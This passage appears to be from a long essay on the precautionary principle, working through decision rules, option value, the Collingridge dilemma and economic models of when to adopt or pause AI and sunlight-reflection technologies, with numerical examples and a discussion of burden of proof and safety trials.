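Suppose a city learns that chlorine in its drinking water forms by-products that may cause cancer. A rule against every plausible threat to health would forbid chlorination. It would also forbid ending chlorination, because untreated water can spread cholera, so this version fails the test. The city can tighten both conditions by considering only well-documented threats to many lives. That version forbids ending chlorination and allows the city to continue chlorinating. If the city still wants fewer by-products, it can filter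 the water before adding chlorine, and it should choose the cheapest filter that works.

Consistency alone does not determine the standard, though. If the city counted only cancers as damage and accepted mere suspicion as evidence, it could consistently ban chlorination. Steel could fairly reply that nobody has a good reason to count cancers and ignore cholera, but then the city needs an argument beyond consistency about which harms matter and how good the evidence is. His test is most useful where the evidence for one danger is much better than for the other, as it is with cholera.

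The philosopher Stephen Gardiner instead limits the rule to a small class of decisions. He starts from *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. Applied everywhere, maximin is absurdly cautious. If one option yields 7 in good circumstances and 6 in bad ones, and another yields 15 or 5, maximin picks the first because 6 is better than 5. Yet if good circumstances have a probability of 99 per cent, the first option is worth 6.99 on average and the second 14.9. Gardiner therefore borrows conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would apply maximin only if

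- nobody can know the probabilities, or any estimate is extremely insecure;
- the people deciding care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
- those outcomes are realistic.

The guaranteed minimum must itself be acceptable.

In the mid-1970s, CFCs in spray cans fit these conditions well. Nobody had a reliable probability for a large loss of ozone, but the threat was credible, a severe loss would have been intolerable, and people gave up little by switching to substitutes. Refrigerators were a harder case because many people cared a great deal about keeping food and medicines cold, and going back to the older refrigerants had its own dangers.

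Gardiner's version avoids Sunstein's objection. If acting and refraining could both end in something unacceptable, no option guarantees an acceptable minimum, and the rule doesn't apply. It therefore gives no guidance in those cases, which are often the ones people most want help with. Gardiner thinks disputes over precaution against climate change are really about whether the rule's conditions hold, for example which outcomes are unacceptable. His version at least makes clear which questions the two sides should be debating.

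Even people who agree to be cautious may choose differently when they have no probabilities. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would do some harm to animals that drink the water. Scientists disagree about whether the treatment is necessary, superfluous or useless. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, the possible results are:

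| | The treatment is necessary and works | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin the authorities do nothing, because the worst result of doing nothing is −12 and the worst result of treating the lake is −17. Another rule, *minimax regret*, measures how far each option could fall short of the best result available in the same circumstances, and selects the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Treating the lake can fall short by at most 5 and doing nothing by as much as 7, so under this rule they should treat it. Hansson considers maximin the truly precautionary rule because precaution is about avoiding the worst. Others prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits lost through caution. The choice is relevant to sunlight reflection, which would also have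 side effects and might turn out to be necessary, unnecessary or useless.

### Repeated exposure to ruin

Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, published a mathematical case for precaution with several co-authors in 2014. They reserve the principle for harm that can spread through a whole system and end in ruin, an unrecoverable total loss such as human extinction. In such cases they want near-certainty that a technology is safe before anyone deploys it. They apply the principle to genetically modified crops but not in general to nuclear power, because they consider the harm from nuclear accidents more limited and better understood.

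The mathematics is simple. If an activity carries a probability *p* of ruin each time, people survive one exposure with probability 1 − *p*. If the exposures are independent, they survive *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability of ruin at some point is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each independent exposure carries a 0.001 probability of ruin, the cumulative probability is about 10 per cent after a hundred exposures, 63 per cent after a thousand and more than 99 per cent after five thousand. Averages can hide this danger. A lender who loses one loan in a thousand can cover the loss from the other 999, but an extinct species cannot recover. People who keep accepting a fixed risk of ruin will almost certainly be ruined eventually, however attractive each gamble looks.

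The figure of 63 per cent assumes that the risk is repeated. A single deployment with a one-in-a-thousand risk of ruin carries only that risk. Taleb and his co-authors could answer that a society which accepts one such risk will accept more, so *n* should count every technology it treats this way. That seems right for a general policy, but the risks need not stay the same. The total probability of ruin can never exceed the sum of the separate risks. If the first deployment has a risk of 0.001 and people learn enough to halve the risk each time, the total stays below 0.002 however many deployments follow.

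The formula also requires the exposures to be independent, and for new technologies they often aren't. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that a new compound has a property that makes its first use disastrous, and that otherwise it is harmless. A thousand uses then carry the same risk as one, because they all depend on whether the compound has that property. The formula suits dangers that arise afresh each time, such as accidents or wars. Earlier exposures can also make later ones more dangerous. CFCs accumulated in the air, so a harmless first decade gave no assurance that the fifth would be safe.

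The argument also depends on people being able to avoid ruin by abstaining. If, for example, the risk of ruin in each period is 0.002 for those who abstain and 0.001 for those who deploy, then the probability of ruin after a thousand periods is about 86 per cent for those who abstain and 63 per cent for those who deploy, so the same formula favours deployment. Using it against a technology requires showing that abstaining is safer, which again takes evidence about both options.

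The formula also does not give the value of *p*. If *p* is one in a billion, a thousand exposures add up to a risk of about one in a million, which most people would accept for a large benefit. Taleb and his co-authors want proponents to supply the evidence of safety, but the mathematics does not determine how much evidence is enough. It does give a good reason to treat extinction differently from a large financial loss, and to be suspicious of a long series of gambles that each look small.

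### Sunlight reflection under the different versions

Most precautionary rules assume that the present is safe and the new technology is risky. Sunlight reflection does not fit this assumption, because its supporters offer it as a precaution against a dangerous climate. Under paragraph 11(b) of the World Charter for Nature, large-scale use of stratospheric particles to reflect sunlight still clearly should not proceed, because it surely poses a significant risk and researchers do not fully understand its effects. Opponents can appeal to Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration by citing the threat from the particles, and supporters can appeal to it by citing the threat from warming. The Wingspread Statement places the burden of proof on those who want to deploy the particles, but it also requires them to examine every alternative, including no action.

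Gardiner's conditions hold only if some option has a tolerable worst case. Davies and Vinders argue that treating fast emissions cuts as such an option confuses a safe outcome with a safe decision. A world with low emissions may well be safe, but a government that prepares only for that world takes the risk that other countries will keep emitting. For such a government, the worst case of abstaining from sunlight reflection is extreme warming with no means of cooling the planet.

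Davies and Vinders conclude that EU law can deal with both the dangers of going ahead and the dangers of holding back, mainly by requiring a fair procedure. EU institutions would have to survey both sets of risks before deciding whether to fund research, and certainly before any deployment. Any precautionary restriction would have to be no stricter than necessary, and officials would have to review it as knowledge changes. Davies and Vinders fault a report by independent experts for the Commission because it examined the dangers of sunlight reflection but neglected the danger of being without it. They make the same objection to the European Group on Ethics, an advisory body that recommended a temporary moratorium on large-scale experiments. The recommendation seems modest to them, but the group did not consider that delay might make the technology available too late.

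A Horizon project on responsible research into sunlight reflection helped fund the article, so readers may be wary of its criticism of a moratorium. Still, the complaint about one-sidedness is sound, and it applies equally to supporters who count only the dangers of warming. Officials cannot use the procedure to determine which danger is greater, as Davies and Vinders accept. In their account, EU law could in principle forbid a decision that ignores very serious environmental harm, but it leaves wide discretion, and in practice precaution has mostly justified caution without requiring it.

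Much of the opposition to research concerns its political effects rather than the physical effects of the particles. Critics fear that the public will lose interest in cutting emissions, that states will quarrel over the technology, and that research will slide into deployment. Davies and Vinders compare the worry about emissions to rejecting a new lung cancer treatment because it might discourage people from quitting smoking. They don't treat these risks as legally irrelevant, but officials would first have to ask whether milder measures could contain them.

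The philosopher Daniel Callies rejected the slippery slope argument against research because research need not lead to deployment and deployment might not be wrong. Andow (2023), in *Slippery slope arguments as precautionary arguments*, replies that critics of the research need to claim much less. Research creates careers, institutions and sunk costs, which might make later decisions about deployment insensitive to moral objections. If that threat is credible, he argues, a precautionary principle can justify heavy regulation or a moratorium, even though nobody has shown that research inevitably leads to deployment.

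Andow makes the argument easier to defend by lowering the level of knowledge it needs, but the opposite fear also meets that lower standard. It is credible that, without research, governments will face a climate emergency unprepared or hastily deploy something nobody has studied. By Steel's consistency test, a rule that acts on both fears can recommend neither research nor a moratorium. Andow therefore needs evidence that the momentum of research is the better supported danger, such as cases from other fields where scientists developed a technology and governments then found it hard to refuse. Davies and Vinders consider both fears plausible and neither well measured, which seems about right.

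They also hold that any permanent decision for or against research or deployment would be unlawful, because precautionary decisions must remain open to review. By that reasoning, how long a decision lasts matters as much as whether it is for or against. A government can lift a moratorium when the evidence changes, but it cannot end strong cooling both quickly and safely.

### Precaution and AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted developers to build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. In Manson's terms, the damage they feared ranged from a flood of propaganda to humans losing control of their civilisation, and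 the remedy was a pause. Like the World Charter for Nature, the letter required knowledge of safety before anyone could go ahead.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, took the opposite side in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that October. He counted the precautionary principle among the enemies of progress and argued that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. This is Sunstein's point that holding back also does harm, and it is correct as a general warning. To argue against a particular pause, Andreessen would also need to give some reason to think that the delayed systems would have prevented those deaths and that existing models or other means could not have. The signatories would have to explain what they mean by "confident". It could mean a developer's own opinion, a favourable result from outside testers or the near-certainty that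 Taleb demands, and each standard would hold back a different set of systems.

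## When waiting to learn is worth its cost

Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on what people would learn during it and what they would give up. Since the 1970s, economists have compared the two using *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open while people learn more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a wilderness that nobody could restore after developers destroyed it. Its future value was uncertain, but people might learn more about it later, and they could act on what they learned only if the wilderness was still there. Arrow and Fisher therefore gave preservation extra value. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He showed that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average choose the irreversible option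 too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, waiting has option value only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If any of these is missing, waiting may still have other merits.

### A choice over two periods

Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. But with a probability of 0.2, it has a hidden fault that turns the second benefit into a loss of 60. Everyone will know before the second period begins whether the fault exists.

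| Choice in the first period | Total if there is no fault | Total if there is a fault | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy, with no way to stop | 20 | −50 | 6 |
| Wait, then deploy if there is no fault | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Deploy, and stop if there is a fault | 20 | 10 | 18 |

Irreversible deployment is worth 6 on average, but waiting is worth 8. Henry's planner, who works only with averages, would miss this. In the second period the technology yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4 on average, so the planner would expect never to deploy it after a delay and would value waiting at 0. The missing 8 is the option value. The table also shows that a reliable off switch is worth up to 10, because people with one can deploy at once and expect 18, while people without one do best to wait and expect 8.

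If the probability of the fault is *p*, irreversible deployment is worth 20 − 70*p* and waiting is worth 10 − 10*p*. Deploying at once is better only if *p* is below 1/6, because waiting gives up the first period's benefit of 10 but avoids a loss of 60 with probability *p*. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the same rule for businesses, which should commit to an irreversible investment only when deferring it costs more than they can expect to gain by waiting.

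The size of the second period's benefit does not affect this comparison, because people who wait collect it too. If it were 1,000 instead of 10, the technology would be far more attractive, but the case for deploying it immediately would be no stronger. Advocates of speed therefore have to point to benefits that would be lost by waiting. In this example, those benefits would have to exceed 12 for immediate deployment to be the better choice at a probability of 0.2.

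The case for waiting also depends on learning something. If the first period teaches people nothing, those who waited face an average loss of 4 in the second period and will not deploy. Waiting is then worth 0, and deploying at once, still worth 6, wins. Real research usually lies somewhere between perfect knowledge and none. Suppose it never raises a false alarm and finds the fault, if there is one, with probability *q*. Deploying after a reassuring result is then worth

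0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × (1 − *q*) × 60 = 12*q* − 4

This exceeds 6 only if *q* is above 5/6, so research that would find the fault half the time does not justify the delay. If the research would find the fault less than a third of the time, the technology should not be deployed even after a reassuring result, so the research could not change the decision.

Sometimes only a trial can reveal whether a technology is faulty. Waiting to run the trial has an expected value of 8 minus the trial's cost, so the trial is worth running if it costs less than 2. Above that price, deploying without a trial has the better average result because the possible loss is modest. If the fault caused a loss of 600, irreversible deployment without a trial would be worth −102 on average, and a trial would be worth running at any price below 8. The worse the possible harm, the more it is worth paying for a trial, up to the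 full value of being able to use the technology safely.

### When expected learning favours caution

Expecting to learn more tomorrow is often not a reason to be more careful today, as Gollier, Jullien and Treich show in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (2000). They start from a theorem that the economist Larry Epstein proved in 1980. Better information widens the range of beliefs people might later hold, since some findings will be alarming and others reassuring. Epstein showed that people who expect such information should take less of a risky step today if an extra unit of that step is worth less, on average across those possible beliefs, than under the intermediate belief they would otherwise keep. If it is worth more, they should take more. The theorem is general, but it does not establish which case applies.

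Gollier and colleagues model a substance that builds up in the environment and may prove toxic, with damage proportional to the amount still present. Expecting better information has two opposite effects on how much of the substance people should use now. They will be able to adjust their later use to the facts, which makes them better off on average and gives them less reason to hold back today. But their later use will also vary more, because they will use a lot after good news and little after bad. That makes the future less certain, which gives prudent people a reason to use less now.

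Which effect is stronger depends on people's attitudes to risk. Let *v* be the satisfaction people get from a given level of consumption. Economists measure risk aversion by *A* = −*v*″/*v*′, and prudence, the tendency to save when the future becomes less certain, by *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″. For small risks, and for risks with only two possible levels of damage, the prospect of better information justifies less use today only if *P* is greater than 2*A*. In the most common family of utility functions, *A* equals γ/*x* and *P* equals (γ + 1)/*x* at consumption *x*, so the condition holds only when γ is below 1. A person with a γ of 1 would be indifferent to an even chance of doubling or halving everything they consume. Only people less risk-averse than that should cut back because they expect to learn more. Estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so the condition may well fail.

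Gollier and colleagues add irreversibility by assuming that nobody can remove the substance faster than it decays. This favours restraint, because people who use less now are less likely to wish later that they could take some back. In one of their simulations, γ is 0.5 and research is expected to shift the odds of high versus low damage from 50:50 to either 70:30 or 30:70. The prospect of this research cuts the best level of use today from 10 to 4 if people can reverse the build-up, and to less than 2 if they cannot. When γ is 2, the two effects conflict, and expecting to learn more can either raise or lower use.

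Precautions can be irreversible too. Gollier and colleagues cite the economist Charles Kolstad, who pointed out that a society that invests in pollution control cannot quickly get its money back if it later learns that the pollution does little damage. When a precaution is hard to reverse in this way, the prospect of learning is a reason to delay it.

Expecting to learn more favours caution when the dangerous step is irreversible, the knowledge will arrive without taking that step, and it could still change what people do. It doesn't favour caution when the precaution itself is the costly commitment, or when people can adapt so well later that they need to sacrifice less now. Gollier and Treich conclude in *Option Value and Precaution* that option value alone gives the precautionary principle a weak economic basis. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* is more favourable, finding that irreversibility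 calls for restraint in more situations than economists generally recognise, though not where people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. The irreversible harm from the technologies considered here may be large enough to outweigh the subtler effects, but that argument relies on the size of the harm as well as on the prospect of learning.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The two-period example assumes that people can learn about a technology while they hold it back. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a situation in which they cannot learn this way. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but its effects are hard to foresee. By the time the effects are plain, the technology is so entrenched that changing it is difficult, slow and expensive. This is now known as the Collingridge dilemma.

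Economists who write about AI warn that by the time a technology's harms are known, it may be too entrenched to change. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, suggest that once secondary schools have come to rely on chatbots, it may be impossible to end their use even if they turn out to harm learning. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites nuclear power, where early choices made for military reasons shaped later reactors at the expense of designs that might have been safer or more efficient. He fears that by the time harms from AI emerge, one kind of system will have advanced so far that switching to another will be impractical.

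The dilemma describes a tendency, and each half has exceptions. People can sometimes foresee harm early because it follows from what they already know or can test on a small scale. Drug trials, for example, reveal many side effects in a few thousand patients before millions take the medicine. A technology can also remain easy to change after it is widely used, as with CFCs in spray cans, which were easy to replace because substitutes existed. Gans therefore wants governments to fund several approaches to AI, including ones that companies neglect, so that an alternative is ready if the leading approach proves harmful.

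Collingridge's dilemma is too optimistic for some technologies. In his account, a technology becomes entrenched gradually, so people already using it have time to notice early signs of trouble and change it. A gene drive that spreads by itself may not allow that time, because people can lose control of it at the first successful release, when they know almost nothing about its effects in the wild.

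### Slow or fast adoption of AI

Acemoglu and Lensman built a model to find out how fast an economy should adopt a technology like generative AI. Every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may lead to a disaster, by which they mean that it turns out to have many harmful uses, and an industry that is using it at that point may be unable to switch back. A planner does not know whether a disaster is coming but becomes more confident with every year that passes without one. If μ is the probability that one is coming, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would then strike, μ falls during quiet years at the rate

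λμ(1 − μ)

In their numerical example, μ starts at 20 per cent, twice the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts, because they also want to cover lesser harms. They assume that if a disaster is coming, it arrives after twenty years on average. Twenty years without a disaster reduce μ to about 8 per cent, and forty reduce it to about 3 per cent.

An industry should switch to the new technology as soon as the extra output outweighs the expected loss from getting stuck with it. That expected loss is the current chance of a disaster, multiplied by the chance that the industry cannot switch back and by the lasting loss if it cannot. The planner makes the same comparison as in the two-period example, but repeats it for each industry as beliefs change. Industries where misuse would do the least damage switch first, and others follow as the planner becomes more confident.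 Acemoglu and Lensman assume damages of one to five times an industry's output and a 50 per cent chance of getting stuck. Under these assumptions, if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year and the old one by 2 per cent, full adoption should take about forty years.

If the new technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption should take almost sixty years. When the potential damage is large compared with output, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, for two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and when most of its benefits lie far in the future, a short delay gives up only a small part of them. If the potential damage is small, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

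Private firms would move faster than this because they bear only part of the damage. Industries may even adopt the technology in the wrong order. For example, a social media company could profit from AI that floods its platform with disinformation and harms democracy. A uniform tax on the technology would slow every firm down but not change the order, so Acemoglu and Lensman also consider banning it in the most dangerous industries until people know more.

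The case for slowness explicitly assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed however many industries use the technology. The justification given is that people can gradually recognise many kinds of misuse without widespread adoption. Gans calls this "lab learning", and his model differs by replacing it with learning by doing. In his model, people can discover a harm only through use, and the chance of discovering it rises in proportion to the scale of adoption.

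Suppose adoption brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but also does damage of 60 in each period if the technology is harmful, which has a probability of 20 per cent. Adoption in the first period then loses 2 on average, so a planner who could not learn would not adopt. Under Gans's assumption, full adoption reveals whether the technology is harmful. If the planner can then withdraw it, the second period adds 8 on average, for a total of 6. Being able to learn and withdraw makes adoption worthwhile up to a probability of harm of about 29 per cent, compared with 17 per cent otherwise.

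If the planner cannot withdraw the technology, full adoption shows whether it is harmful only when it is too late to act. A smaller trial may still be worthwhile because it limits how much adoption the planner is stuck with. At an 18 per cent probability of harm, adoption at 45 per cent of full scale is worth about 1.1, while abstaining is worth 0 and full adoption loses 1.6. At 20 per cent, no trial is worthwhile. Gans's argument for learning by doing is therefore strong for technologies that people can withdraw but much weaker for irreversible ones, which raise the hardest questions.

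Neither assumption is right for every harm. Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well for drugs and buildings, which behave much the same in use as in the test, but he doubts that they can reveal how people will change their behaviour around AI. A school trial, for example, might find that chatbots demotivate students whose assessments no longer mean much, but miss new ways of learning that take several years to develop. For CFCs, both assumptions were partly right. Lovelock needed some gas in the air to trace it, but presumably much less than industry had released. Molina and Rowland then worked out the mechanism mainly by calculation.

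CFCs also show that time without an accident is informative only if an accident would probably have happened by then and somebody would have noticed. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the roughly forty years without bad news before the 1974 warning would have been enough to reduce a suspicion of harm from 20 per cent to 3 per cent. But CFCs were still accumulating during those years, and nobody was measuring their effect on the ozone layer.

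The two sides are closer on policy than their models suggest. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, which could justify trying the technology in a few industries first. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans proposes small experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while people can still limit the damage. Such experiments could provide much of the benefit of both kinds of learning if the technology stays where its users put it. They are harder to rely on when the technology could spread beyond even a small experiment.

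### Counting the cost of delay in lives

In the two-period example, delay cost 10 units of benefit. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts it in human lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supposes that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could cure ageing and disease. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Let *x* be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

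(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. The figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence would only extend the remaining 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33 per cent.

More importantly, the 97 per cent comes from comparing an immediate launch with never launching, so it is not a reason against waiting for a safer launch, as Bostrom shows with his later models. On his assumptions, the average person has roughly a one-in-forty chance of dying during a year's delay. If launching now carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and another year of research would halve it, a person's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is 0.975 × 0.9, or about 88 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for launching now. If the year would lower the risk only to 19 per cent, the chance is about 79 per cent, and waiting is slightly worse.

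The best delay is longest when safety research makes steady but fairly slow progress, because a short wait is enough if progress is very fast and waiting achieves little if it is very slow. In most of Bostrom's cases the best delay is no more than a few years, though if the risk is extreme and research cannot reduce it, the best choice is never to launch. He expects research to go fastest once developers have the finished system and can test it under controlled conditions. For many settings of his model, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment.

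Bostrom also replaces the fixed delay with a rule that depends on test results. Under this rule, developers launch early if the system keeps passing its tests and hold it back if it keeps failing. Testing has option value here too, but only if decision-makers will let a bad result stop them. Developers who have already promised investors a launch date may gain nothing from the same tests.

The strongest reason to resist Bostrom's conclusion is that it counts only people who are already alive. Human extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that if those generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, he says he would not argue that the narrower view is correct, only that it may be part of a more plausible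 one. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, concluded that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept more.

People alive today also have different interests. The old and the sick have less time to wait, so on Bostrom's assumptions they should favour an earlier launch than the young and healthy, but not all of them do. The mathematician Olle Häggström is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, but a patient can refuse surgery without refusing it for everyone else. Surgeons can also learn from one patient's death and do better with the next.

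A pause may also fail to deliver what its supporters expect. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen. Development might move to less careful companies or into secret military programmes. Computer hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. If the pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse another one later, when it would do more good. A temporary pause might also become a permanent ban, and people would then lose the choice that waiting was meant to preserve.

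## Who must prove safety, and how strong the proof must be

A pause does little good unless people agree on what would end it and who must supply the evidence. The side with the *burden of proof* must supply the evidence, and it loses the decision if the evidence falls short. Who has the burden hardly matters when the facts are plain, but it can decide the outcome for a new technology, because the side that has it loses for as long as nobody knows enough.

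### Medicines and older chemicals

American law has long placed the burden of proof on companies for medicines but on the government for industrial chemicals. A company that wants to sell a new medicine must first convince the Food and Drug Administration, with trials on animals and people, that it is safe and effective for its intended use. A 1976 law left about 60,000 industrial chemicals on sale and let the Environmental Protection Agency restrict one only after showing that it posed an unreasonable risk. The agency spent ten years building a case against asbestos and banned most uses in 1989. Two years later a federal court threw out most of the ban, partly because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail. Congress relaxed that requirement in 2016.

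The two arrangements also reward different behaviour. A drug company has to pay for research before it can sell anything, whereas a manufacturer whose product is already on sale may be better off if nobody studies it, and can gain time by disputing any study that appears. Hansen and Tickner's chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published by the European Environment Agency in 2013, cites leaked documents showing that some regulated companies recruited scientists and media experts to cast doubt on hazards, whether or not the hazards were real. But the medicine rule tends to make officials too cautious, because they have to face the victims of a harmful drug they approved, while people who die waiting for a good one rarely know that it would have saved them.

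Daniel Schmachtenberger, of the Consilience Project, wants something like the medicine rule for every technology that could do irreversible harm on a catastrophic scale. He argued in an interview about AI and the environment on Nate Hagens's podcast, The Great Simplification (2024), that developers should have to prove safety before they go ahead when the uncertainty is large and the chance of such harm is not trivial. Regulators have usually waited for the damage. Companies put lead in petrol, and regulators acted only after Americans had lost a billion IQ points, by his figure. Society survived learning about lead and the pesticide DDT that way. Schmachtenberger doubts that it would survive doing the same with technologies that are far more powerful and spread faster, because nobody would have the chance to see the harm and reverse it.

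Lead supports his argument better than CFCs would. Doctors already knew lead was a poison when Thomas Midgley, who later headed the work on CFCs, introduced it as a fuel additive in the 1920s. A duty to prove safety would have forced his employers to answer a question people were already asking. With CFCs, Midgley's team would have met the same requirement, because nobody knew to ask about ozone.

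Hagens asked who would enforce such a rule. The leaders of AI companies could reply that nuclear war and ecological collapse are close enough to make AI an acceptable risk even on precautionary grounds. Schmachtenberger answered that whoever is ahead in an arms race is strong enough to offer the others a binding agreement. Such an agreement might start a pause, but someone other than the developer would still have to judge the evidence of safety, because a developer that judges its own evidence does not really carry the burden of proof.

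### Safe enough for a stated use

Critics of the medicine rule object that nobody can prove a technology safe, because there is always another possible harm to test for. For example, the International Agency for Research on Cancer requires strong evidence before classifying a substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans, and Hansen and Tickner found only one substance in that class.

They also describe how the problem arose with food irradiation, which kills germs and insects in food but creates many new compounds. To test these like ordinary food additives, researchers would have had to isolate each one and feed it to animals separately, which was impossible. Researchers instead tried to build in a safety margin by feeding animals food irradiated at very high doses, but the animals refused to eat it. When the FDA reviewed more than 400 toxicological studies in the 1980s, it considered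 only five good enough to support safety on their own. It still approved doses of up to one kilogray, because at that level the new compounds would be too scarce to matter.

The FDA could not have shown that irradiation is harmless at every dose, but it could defend a narrower claim. A *safety case* does this more formally. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A bridge's engineers might claim that lorries of up to 40 tonnes can cross it for fifty years with less than a one-in-a-million chance of collapse in any year. They would divide this into smaller claims about the steel, the foundations and the traffic, and give evidence for each. Britain has required a safety case for every offshore oil platform since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

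A safety case only partly answers the objection. Critics can attack a particular step of it instead of asking for proof of safety in general, and the proponent knows what would count as success. But engineers can give evidence only about hazards they have thought of, so CFCs would have passed this test too.

### How small the probability of harm must be

Where the bound should lie depends on what people stand to gain and lose. Suppose a deployment brings a benefit *B* if all goes well and a loss *L* if it does not, and that *p* is the probability of harm. On average, the deployment yields

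(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*

which is positive only if

*p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*)

If the loss would be 99 times the benefit, deployment is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 1 per cent. If loss and benefit are equal, the limit is 50 per cent, much like the civil courts' rule of accepting the more probable account.

The formula also gives a reason for moving the burden of proof. If releasing an unsafe technology is 99 times as bad as refusing a safe one, the proponent should have to show that safety is at least 99 per cent probable. When wrongly refusing is far worse, as with a treatment for patients who will otherwise die within weeks, an objector should have to show that harm is nearly certain. Schmachtenberger's rule follows if irreversible catastrophe makes *L* very large, but less clearly if the technology would also prevent a catastrophe, because that benefit counts towards *B*.

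The limit is an upper bound because it compares deploying with never deploying, rather than with waiting. In the earlier two-period example, the limit would be about 29 per cent, but waiting was better than deploying at anything above 17 per cent.

In a later episode of Hagens's podcast, The Great Simplification (2025), the AI researcher Nate Soares compared AI developers to engineers who invite passengers onto an aeroplane without landing gear. The engineers plan to build the gear in flight and put their chance of success at 80 per cent. By the formula, a passenger should board only if the trip is worth more than a quarter of what he would lose by dying. Soares adds that even the optimists in the field put the risk that AI kills everyone at about 10 per cent. If so, deployment is worthwhile only if the benefit exceeds a ninth of everything that extinction would destroy. His figure is a summary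 of other people's opinions, not a measurement. Even a reliable figure would not settle whether to deploy, because the answer also depends on what *L* includes. Bostrom's limit of 97 per cent comes from the same formula, and it falls towards zero if *L* includes everyone who might live in the future.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the bigger the possible disaster, the lower the probability that deserves attention. The standard philosophical objection, called "Pascal's mugging", is that anyone could then block anything by inventing a large enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny, but that doesn't help in cases where they are tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg offer a better reply in *Probing the Improbable* (2008). No plausible mechanism connects dropping a pencil with the end of the world, and *not* dropping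 it seems just as dangerous, so the two imaginary risks cancel out. It therefore seems fair that objectors should have to describe how the harm might come about, as Molina and Rowland did for ozone, before a proponent owes them an answer.

### What trials can establish

The most direct way to show that a risk is below a bound is to try the technology many times and count the failures. Suppose each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is

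(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ *e*^(−*np*)

If each trial has a probability *p* of failing, the chance of *n* successes in a row is about 5 per cent when *p* is 3/*n*, and lower when *p* is larger. Statisticians therefore call 3/*n* the 95 per cent upper bound on *p* after *n* trials without a failure. A hundred successes give a bound of 3 per cent, and three thousand give one in a thousand. A bound of one in a million requires three million trials without a failure.

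Trials often miss rare side effects because they include too few people. In 1976 the US government began a campaign to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu. About one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. A trial would have had to vaccinate 300,000 to 600,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of including even one case, and a single case would probably have looked like chance. The link emerged only during the campaign, which reached 40 million people.

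Trials also have to resemble the deployment. Testing a gene drive on three million caged mosquitoes can reveal a good deal about how it behaves in cages, but less about how it behaves in the wild. For a technology that acts on the whole planet at once, the only complete trial is the deployment itself. The approximation 3/*n* fails for a single trial, but the exact upper bound on the probability of failure after one success is 95 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, so one success rules out little except a technology that was almost certain to fail.

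### Calculation in place of trial

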